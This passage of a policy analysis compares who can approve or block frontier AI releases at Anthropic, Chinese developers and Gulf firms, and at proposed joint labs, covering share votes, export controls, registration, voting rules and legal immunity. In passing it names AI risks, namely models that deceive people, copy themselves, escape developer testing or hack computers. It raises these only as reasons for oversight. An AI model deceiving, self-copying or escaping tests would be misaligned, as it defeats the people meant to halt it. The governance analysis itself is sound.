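Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so any government with enough money can now buy part of it. Buying control would be much harder. Three groups share formal power over the company.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). They can elect three of the seven directors.

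The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It appoints and can remove the other four directors, which makes it the strongest check on the founders. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

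Public shareholders, together with other investors, hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, so they can never outvote the founders. They can sell their shares or sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a holder of $2 million in shares of such a listed company can ask a court to enforce that duty, but a lawsuit would take far longer than a release.

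A government that bought every share on the market would therefore still lose every general vote and would not choose any directors. Only a law such as Sanders's, or a contract with Anthropic, would give it more power. Sanders's bill would probably affect the Trust too, because the Trust's power to appoint directors comes from its own class of stock. If the government owned half of that class, it and the trustees would have to agree on four of the seven directors.

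None of this settles who decides on a particular release. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus does not make this clear, and Frazier had found no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety procedure, the chief executive and a designated officer decided, and had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. The Trust could object at that point, but its strongest remedy would be to replace directors, and the new board could then replace the chief executive. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

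The government could also seize the shares outright. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government seizes private property but does not otherwise limit what it can seize. In Porcaro's simplest example, the government takes control of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each by paying $200 million. When Porcaro wrote, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than the US defence budget.

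Porcaro thinks the price might be much lower. Anthropic's structure suggests one way that could happen, since the founders' special share and the Trust's stock carry a great deal of power but probably little claim on profits. A court would have to decide what such shares are worth to their owners, and if it counted only the money they bring in, it could put a low price on the power to run the company.

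### Stopping a model without owning a share

The strongest American interventions of 2026 did not involve shares. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards, PYMNTS reports. The order was meant to keep foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic suspended access to both, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration.

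Export controls restricted at least one model that was already in use, which a veto over releases could not have done. But they depend on who receives a technology, so they give the government little control over a model that Americans use to harm other Americans, or one that breaks out of its developer's tests. The other main tool, a review of new models before release, was voluntary in July, though a developer that had just watched the government restrict a competitor would think carefully before declining.

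In October, Politico published Anthropic's own proposal for a permanent government power to block models, a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

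The draft reverses the burden of proof used at ITER, where the project has to satisfy the French regulator before it can weld. Under Anthropic's version, the release would go ahead unless the government acted in time and won. The word "imminent" would make this harder for the government, because a model that helps someone design a weapon may cause no harm until months after its release, and by then the weights could be public. But a court hearing protects companies from a government that blocks models for political reasons, and US Steel's golden share does not provide that protection.

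The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason to take that risk seriously, because the state wanted fewer limits on deployment than the company did. Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cut the company off, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

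Anthropic refused again. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

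Anthropic could refuse to drop its two limits on deployment because the Pentagon was only a customer. Anthropic lost business by refusing, and a smaller company might have given in. If the government had controlled the board, its directors could have dropped the limits without any public argument. In this dispute the company tried to restrict deployment, whereas plans for state ownership tend to assume that the state will be the cautious partner.

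### Bostrom's case for widely held companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather improve the present system than replace it with a state project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more ordinary companies build artificial general intelligence, with shares that people and governments worldwide can buy. Foreign governments, including rivals, could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per country.

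The host government could still regulate the company, for example by blocking a product or shutting down work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom suggests writing these promises into laws and treaties and placing many of the company's data centres abroad, to make the promises hard to break.

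The argument is largely about incentives. Rich and powerful people who own part of the company have a reason to defend its property rights, and foreign powers that share in the profits have less reason to race. Property law is also old and tested, whereas a new international body would have to work the first time. Bostrom also raises fairness, since a project owned by the US government would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Bostrom puts a nationalised project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

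Those figures measure ownership, and control could be far more concentrated. Bostrom gives an example in which shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, with the last kind going to founders and other key parties. If there were 900 shares of the first kind, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the owners of those 10 shares would hold 1% of the shares but 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85%. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely as well, but Anthropic's listing suggests that founders who can keep control will do so.

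Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a purely American project. It is a weaker reply to the example of Intelsat, whose later rules gave every member government one vote in the Assembly, although the Assembly had limited powers.

Foreign shareholders would also have little protection from the host government, which could lawfully stop them from using what they partly owned. The June order against Anthropic's models did something close to this. Under Bostrom's plan, foreign governments could respond by suing, applying diplomatic pressure or, as a last resort, seizing the data centres on their territory. Seizure might give the model a new owner, who could run it without the safeguards.

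The plan's defences against expropriation also create a safety problem. Spreading a company's computers across many countries to avoid seizure makes it harder for any government to shut the company down for good reasons. A regulator that ordered a halt would need the cooperation of every state with a data centre, and some of those states would own shares. Bostrom could answer that the law would still bind the company's managers in the host country, but that would help only if they chose to obey.

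Bostrom argues that investors may care about more than profit because AGI would affect their lives in other ways too. This is plausible for a pension fund invested across the whole economy, but less so for a trader who plans to sell next month. The number of companies also matters, because if one developer holds back a harmful product, a competitor may sell it. Bostrom sees this as an argument for very few leading developers. The paper does not favor either one company or several. A single company could be patient, but the host government's regulator would then be the only outside body able to stop it, and in the United States that regulator's review of new models was still voluntary in the summer of 2026.

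## China and the Gulf: AI developers that already have state shareholders

Government ownership of AI developers is still mostly a proposal in the United States. Chinese public funds already hold shares in several developers, and the state or the ruling family controls the main developers in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese government gets most of its power over releases from regulation, however, and the Gulf companies depend on chips that the American government can withhold.

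### City funds in Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, in 2019. When Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, China Daily (2026) reported that its backers included Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds. In March 2025 alone, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million).

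None of these cities bought control. Investors valued Zhipu at about 24 billion yuan before the listing, so Hangzhou's one billion yuan would have bought roughly 4%. Caproasia, a financial news site, names the founder, Tang Jie, and the chairman, Liu Debing, as the key controlling shareholders. The funds have not published their shareholder agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether any fund ever had a right to approve models. Any fund that did probably lost it when Zhipu listed in January 2026, because the Hong Kong exchange generally requires early investors to give up special rights at listing.

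Zhipu's shareholders vote on some matters. In a stock exchange filing, the company, formally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, asks them to approve a share issue in Shanghai by special resolution, which takes two-thirds of the votes under Chinese company law. China's securities regulator must also approve the issue. Company law does not require a shareholder vote on a model release.

State-owned China Mobile is the largest shareholder in iFlytek, a speech and language AI developer, with a stake of about 10%, but iFlytek's founder controls the company.

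In July 2026, Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, among others, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Ownership seems to have mattered little, since these companies have very different shareholders and the government did not need a stake in any of them to hold these talks.

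### A 1% share and a seat on the board

China's closest counterpart to the American golden share in US Steel is the "special management share". A state body buys a small stake, usually 1%, that carries extra rights in a company handling online content. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

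In 2021, a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party member. AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* reports that Wu has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the division of profits, and some control over content. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, says that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina also brought vetoes over important corporate decisions, which would matter more than one vote in three.

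These shares do not by themselves show that the state can block an AI model. A right to review content might extend to a chatbot's answers, but no published agreement settles whether it does. The share is also in a subsidiary, and the director has no formal say over a model that another part of the group builds. For example, in January 2023 a CAC-linked fund bought 1% of an Alibaba unit to tighten control over a video site and a web browser, but a different part of Alibaba develops its Qwen models. Chinese business records list shareholders and directors, but The Irish Times found it unclear what rights the government would gain in many of the deals.

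### Registration before a public launch

A Chinese company has to register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public, whoever owns the company. The first group to get through, at the end of August 2023, included Zhipu, ByteDance and Baidu. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The developer tests the model, or hires an assessor to do so, under a technical standard of 2024 that became a national standard in 2025.
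2. It sends the results to the cyberspace office of its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked words and an account of its training data.
3. The provincial office checks the file, tries out the model and may ask for changes.
4. The CAC reviews the case and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a shorter local procedure. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

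The interim measures of 2023 require only a security assessment and a filing that describes the algorithm, not a licence. Registration works like a licence because companies wait for it before they launch, so the regulator can delay a release by not finishing its review.

The standard lists 31 risks, mostly about what the model writes. They include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of privacy or copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

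A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for offensive language, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a biological weapon. The 2024 version told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and weapons, but set no test or threshold for these abilities.

Registration also leaves decisions about training and testing to the developer. The measures do not require approval for a training run, and they exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in China. A Chinese lab could repeat the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in without having to register anything. It is less clear whether publishing weights requires registration. The measures regulate services, and a developer that only uploads a file may not be providing one, though anyone who then ran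 the model for the Chinese public would have to register.

After a launch, the CAC can order a company to suspend its service. Victims can also sue, but Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, the provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. A company could cite its registration as evidence of care, but this would be a weak defence against a hacking claim because the registration tests hardly cover hacking.

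### The draft export controls of October 2026

The CAC's rules concern the public in China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control.

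A model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten in ability. The training threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a tenth of the level in MacAskill's draft treaty. A model can drop out of the top ten when rivals improve. Models trained on what China classes as "important data" would need a licence whatever their size.

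荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, counts three Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft controls would affect ERNIE most, because its weights are private and the controls exempt technology that is already public.

The ministry explained the other boundaries in answers published by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table applies them to a model that passes one of the three tests.

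| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through a website, an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers | Not covered |
| As weights that are already public | Not covered |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence, granted almost at once |
| As a copy in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As a copy in a foreign customer's data centre | Ordinary licence |

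China's draft export controls would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data, and of certain agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware.

The draft makes it easier to release a model's weights openly, which nobody can undo, than to sell to a single foreign bank. This makes sense if the main aim is to keep foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology that others lack. It makes less sense as protection against misuse, which the ministry also gives as a reason. A company that could not get a licence to sell to the bank could perhaps publish the weights and let the bank download them. The ministry has not explained whether it could refuse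 an "automatic" licence for a dangerous model.

Registration already gives the state notice of what companies plan to send abroad. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed it within a week and went on to open-source releases and licensing abroad (上游新闻, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). Neither company had replied to Reuters when it published *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the notice the state receives depends on their judgement.

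The state has also used a stronger power, ordering the reversal of a company's sale. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale, based on a security review of foreign investment, but did not restrict what Manus could release. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

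### Rulers as owners in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the same few people run the state and chair the companies, whereas in China officials and company founders are usually different people, although the founders have to heed the officials.

| Company | Main owners | Chair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi), which builds models and data centres | Investors include the state fund Mubadala, the American firm Silver Lake and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser |
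| MGX (Abu Dhabi), which invests in AI | Founded in 2024 by Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia), which builds models and data centres | The state's Public Investment Fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman |

G42 is not listed on a stock exchange and has not published its shareholder agreements. Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). If the country's security interests conflicted with G42's commercial interests, he would represent both, and no public rule gives anyone else the authority to settle the conflict.

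The best-known Emirati models come from public institutes. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of a research council of the Abu Dhabi government, published the weights of its Falcon 40B model in 2023. It initially asked businesses that earned more than $1 million from the model for a 10% royalty, but dropped this condition within days. The institute has not published a rule on who must approve a release. Its managers presumably decide, within limits set by the council and the rulers. No regulator as independent as the French nuclear authority oversees their decisions.

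In September 2025 G42 and a state university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that anyone can download. They built it on an open-weight Qwen model from Alibaba. Alibaba had given up control over such uses when it published the weights, so neither it nor the Chinese government had to approve the release.

MGX has invested in American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The UAE therefore has a financial interest in them, but no published agreement gives MGX a say over their releases.

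### American conditions on Gulf projects

The clearest outside influence on the Gulf companies comes from the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a contract with each other called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. G42 accepted standards for security and responsible use and agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

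Microsoft and G42 have not published the full text of their agreement. Microsoft could reportedly seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London. If so, Washington depends on Microsoft to enforce the terms, and Microsoft earns money from the partnership. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has only one vote on G42's board, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

The US government has more direct influence through export licences for advanced chips. In late 2024 it let Microsoft ship chips to a data centre in the UAE, reportedly on condition that Microsoft keep out people who work for Chinese organisations. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that it described only in general terms.

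The number of chips limits the size of the models. Suppose that each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training achieves a third of that speed. One company's allocation would then provide

35,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations × ⅓ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ operations a year

That is seven or eight times what the European lab can expect from its free computing time. Washington could keep a Gulf developer from training a larger model by refusing the next shipment, without owning a share in the developer. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who are critical of American policy, argue more generally that a country's ability to train its own frontier models may depend on the White House.

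This power weakens once the chips are installed. The American government can punish a breach of the licence or withhold later chips, but it has no documented right to approve a model that G42 or Humain trains. The known conditions concern who may enter the buildings and use the machines. Unless an unpublished condition covers releases, G42 could train a model in a data centre closed to Chinese staff and then publish the weights, which anyone in China could download.

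## Comparing the cases: voting rules, outside checks and gaps in accountability

G42's chair is also the UAE's national security adviser, and no published rule specifies who may approve the company's releases. Most of the other projects have at least partial answers to the five questions. The table shows one consequential step for each project.

| Case and step | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block | If the partners disagree | Who answers afterwards |
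| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN: start the collider | Managers | The Director-General, it seems | A majority of the Council | A tie lets the start go ahead | The Director-General, to the Council |
| ITER: weld the vessel | Managers | The Director-General, once the regulator approves | The French nuclear regulator | Weighted vote, plus Euratom's agreement | ITER, to the regulator and the Council; members are not liable |
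| Airbus: put a new airliner into service | Managers | The regulator, EASA | EASA | The states have no vote on it | Airbus, in ordinary courts |
| Galileo: launch a satellite | The Commission | The security board | Thirteen countries, or four with over 35% of the population | The satellite stays on the ground | The Commission; users have no warranty |
| Intelsat (1964): launch a satellite | Comsat | The committee of signatories | Comsat, or the Europeans together for sixty days | Weighted vote | Comsat, to a committee where it held most votes |
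| OpenAI: release a model | Not specified | The chief executive | The Foundation's board and its safety committee | No partners | The chief executive, to the board; the company, in court |
| Anthropic: release a model | Not specified | The chief executive and one officer, under the 2025 policy | Nobody directly; the Trust can replace directors | Founders win general votes | The chief executive, to the board |
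| US Steel: close a plant | Managers | Managers | The US president | The president's refusal stands | The company, in court |
| Sanders's bill: release a model | Managers | The chief executive, unless the board takes over | Half the directors, if the board votes | No rule for ties | The company, in court |
| Chinese developers: launch a chatbot | The company | The company, after registration | The internet regulator | Shareholders have no vote on it | The company, to the regulator |
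| G42: release a model | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule |
| EFAI: release a model | Not settled | Probably the director | The assembly, if it hears in time | Depends on the statutes | The consortium; members' liability has a cap |
| Belfield's partnership: release a model | Not specified | The US government | Only the US government | Partners can protest or leave | Washington, to partners who might leave |
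| MacAskill's draft: release a model | Not specified | Two-thirds of the votes | The United States, or others with over a third | Weighted vote | No rule on victims |

A 5% stake in OpenAI without special rights would not change the OpenAI row. The clearest safety refusals on public record, at ITER and Airbus, came from regulators with no ownership stake in the projects. The US government has also used its power at US Steel, but to keep a factory running.

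### One release under five voting rules

The column on disagreement depends heavily on voting arithmetic that founders may not check before they sign. Suppose a lab has four members, in which industry votes as a single member with 40%, a large state has 30%, a medium state 20% and a small state 10%. Industry and the large state want to release a model, and the other two states do not. The supporters have 70% of the votes but are only two of the four members.

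The table shows the result under five rules. In the third column, the model stays in the lab unless the members approve its release. In the fourth, the managers may release it unless the members vote to stop them, and the two opposed states propose a stop.

| Rule | Needed to pass a motion | Members must approve the release | Members must vote to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted majority | More than 50% | Released | Released |
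| Weighted two-thirds | At least 66.7% | Released | Released |
| One member, one vote | Three of four members | Held back | Released |
| Consensus | All four members | Held back | Released |
| Weighted majority, and the small state has a veto | More than 50% and no veto | Held back | Released |

Three of the five outcomes differ between the two columns, even though no one's position has changed. The opposed states have 30% of the votes and half the members, which is too little to pass a motion to stop under any of the rules. The small state's veto does not help them, because it can only block a proposal.

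Of the voting rules, consensus is the most affected by whether members must approve a release or a stop. A single objection can block a release that needs approval, but it can also block a decision to stop. The small state could use its 10% to continue a training run that the other 90% wanted to end. Founders who choose consensus because it sounds cautious may therefore make it harder to stop any activity already under way.

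The two-thirds rule gives industry a veto, as it could at EFAI, and industry can use it to block a shutdown. If the model had broken into somebody's computers and all three states wanted to shut it down, their 60% of the vote would be enough under a simple weighted majority but not under the two-thirds rule.

Counting members instead of money isn't safe either. If industry's 40% belonged to four companies with 10% each, the lab would have seven members. The four companies and the large state would then have five of the seven votes under one member, one vote, and the release would pass. An agreement that counts members therefore has to limit membership, or companies could gain votes by joining separately.

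The simplest fix is to use different thresholds for starting and stopping. For example, a release could need two-thirds of the votes, while any one state could order a halt for thirty days. Members with 30% of the votes could extend the halt, so the small and medium states could do so together, but the small state could not do so alone. The lab would again need two-thirds of the votes to resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for an outside supervisor, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend and a fast right of appeal. The drawback is that a state could halt the lab for a month to help one of its own companies. A limit on repeat orders would reduce this risk but not remove it.

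Managers could also move a step from the third column to the fourth by calling a much stronger version of a model an update to the one already on sale, much as ITER's managers read a ban on assembly as a ban on welding only. Someone other than the managers should therefore settle disputes about what counts as a new step.

### Many partners and no named decider

A majority vote doesn't identify a person who can explain the decision. None of the bodies behind Galileo took full responsibility for its main decisions, and at CERN nobody seems to have voted on switching on the collider.

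Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a test for this. By control they mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and that they must answer for failing to do so. Anyone who claims to have such control should be able to supply four things:

- the name of a person with the authority to decide;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
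- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that nobody has.

ITER's hold points compare well with the other cases. The regulator's president signed the refusal of January 2022, the rules date from 2013, the regulator had a year to decide, and the refusal held back the first weld. The chair of Galileo's board signs its decisions, about 200 a year, but there is no public example of a refused launch. OpenAI gave the length of its August 2026 pause as two weeks but did not name the person who ordered it. EFAI cannot yet supply any of the four details given here for ITER, and its founders have only a few months before work starts to name who holds each power.

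Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record made before anyone acts, not just a name published after an accident. It would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether the step was still reversible. Someone would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. A jointly owned lab could also record how each member voted and on whose advice, so that a minister could not later blame the other partners.

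One objection to putting decision-makers' names on the record is that they will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise this themselves, with the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on the outcome. That should help, though a person who approves a release that goes badly will probably still suffer more than one who delays a harmless model. Some bias toward delay might be acceptable for open-weight releases, but it would hinder routine research.

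The paper's evidence is also mostly analogy, drawn from fifty older arrangements that range from football referees to quarantine. Its authors concede that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures would work. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the answer.

The collapse of Credit Suisse is a reason not to rely on formal powers. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had extensive powers over banks and had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A lab's founders could reduce the risk that its supervisor will not use its strongest powers by making the supervisor practise, for example by halting a real training run once a year and measuring how long it takes.

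They could also write down what must be finished before the next step begins. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They do not treat the comparison as a measure of safety, since the length of a review does not show its quality. "Review debt", meaning unresolved findings about one model when training of the next is due to start, should force a pause. This rule suits a joint lab because a council that meets twice a year can approve the list of required checks in advance, even if it cannot judge each model.

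### A regulator that belongs to an owner

The supervisor in this scheme must not depend on the lab for money or a job. The state can provide an independent supervisor for a privately owned lab, but if the state owns part of the lab, its agencies are no longer fully independent of it. There is good evidence on how regulators treat government-owned facilities, although it comes from air and water pollution regulation.

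Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American laws. They used official records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison controlled for factors such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, state and year.

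| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
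| A fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of the gaps are smaller than the percentages suggest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9% higher rate among public facilities means about one extra violator in every hundred. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air comparison to every kind of large facility, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because facilities in the wider group vary so much. Among the enforcement results, only the one on fines is strong. The finding on testing and reporting may matter most for AI, since a lab's managers, like a utility's, control whether staff run the tests and report the results on time.

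Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the different incentives of private firms and public bodies. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A public body is also hard to punish, since a fine takes taxpayers' money and a regulator can rarely close an institution such as the US Navy. It can also appeal to politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered species, then won an exemption from Congress.

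All three would apply to a government's only national AI lab, probably with more force. About 95% of the public utilities in the study belonged to local governments, so the regulator was usually a state or federal agency overseeing a local government. An AI regulator, by contrast, might answer to the same ministers who founded the lab. But the study can't show how a lab with mixed ownership would behave, because it included only 61 public-private partnerships, all water utilities, and counted them as public.

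Privatisation is one possible response to poor compliance by public bodies. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a press release on a study, also mentions stronger incentives and more help to comply. For an AI lab, help could mean a testing budget that managers could not spend on the next training run.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends a more general remedy in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, last revised in 2024. It advises governments to keep owning a company separate from regulating its market. Under the guidelines, the state should be an informed and active owner, but leave management to the company and let the board work without interference. State-owned companies should face the same laws and courts as private ones.

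A state that followed this advice would set the lab's objectives as an owner and stop dangerous releases through a separate regulator. It would not use its shares to block a particular model, since that would be interfering in management. Airbus works roughly this way, while the US president's golden share in US Steel is roughly the opposite. But the guidelines are not binding, and they concern companies, so they might not cover a non-profit research consortium.

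Even EFAI, with seven states and no national regulator in charge, has a version of the problem. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, but it also helped to launch the lab, will decide on its application for legal status and can speak, though not vote, in its assembly. If an EFAI model broke the rules, the Commission would be investigating its own project. Not having a vote helps, but Commission officials would still have to announce that an initiative they had promoted was unsafe.

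### When a victim cannot sue

Victims can sometimes sue when a regulator will not act, but a lab founded by treaty may be immune from lawsuits. No court ruled on whether CERN's collider was dangerous, partly because of this immunity. Two judgments cited later, one European and one American, give some idea of how someone harmed by AI would fare in court.

In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two British programmers asked German courts to recognise them as employees of the European Space Agency, where they had worked for years at the Darmstadt control centre on contracts with outside companies. The courts refused because the agency had immunity. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no breach of the programmers' right to a hearing. It gave weight to whether they had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals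 board or sued the companies that employed them.

A company hacked by an AI lab's model would have neither option, because it would not be on the staff and there might be no contractor to sue. That should make the immunity harder to defend. But in 2013, after relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica had tried to sue the United Nations in the Netherlands, the same court held that the lack of any alternative did not automatically make immunity a breach of their rights. The UN's role in keeping the peace weighed heavily in that case, so an AI lab selling subscriptions could not count on the same treatment.

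American law looks more promising at first. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, over pollution from a coal power plant it had helped finance with a $450 million loan. The corporation argued that international organisations had almost complete immunity. The US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, ruling that they have only the immunity foreign governments have today, which does not cover many commercial activities.

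The farmers still lost, because lower courts decided in 2020 and 2021 that the case was really about conduct in India, not the United States, and that the immunity therefore applied. The Supreme Court had also pointed out that an organisation's founding treaty can grant more protection than ordinary law does.

Selling access to a model in the United States would probably count as commercial. An accident during testing is harder to classify, and the location of the computers could decide the case. In 2017, an appeals court in Washington dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia had infected a home computer in Maryland with spyware. The harm occurred there, but the court held that the exception to immunity for such injuries covers only wrongs committed entirely in the United States. If a treaty lab's model broke into an American company from a data centre in Europe, the lab could claim immunity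 on the same ground.

Founders can avoid these problems when they draft the treaty by waiving immunity for harm to outsiders, or by setting up a claims tribunal with a fund large enough to pay. If they copied ITER's rule that extra money for compensation needs unanimous agreement, the state with 10% in the voting example could block full payment to victims.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

An EDIC such as EFAI will not have CERN's immunity, but parts of its work may fall outside the EU's AI Act. The exemptions depend on what the lab does with the model. State ownership does not exempt the lab, because the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

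| What a shared lab does | Does the AI Act apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Sells access to a general-purpose model | Yes |
| Supplies an AI system to a tax office or police force | Yes |
| Supplies a system only for military, defence or national security use | No |
| Develops a model solely for scientific research | No |
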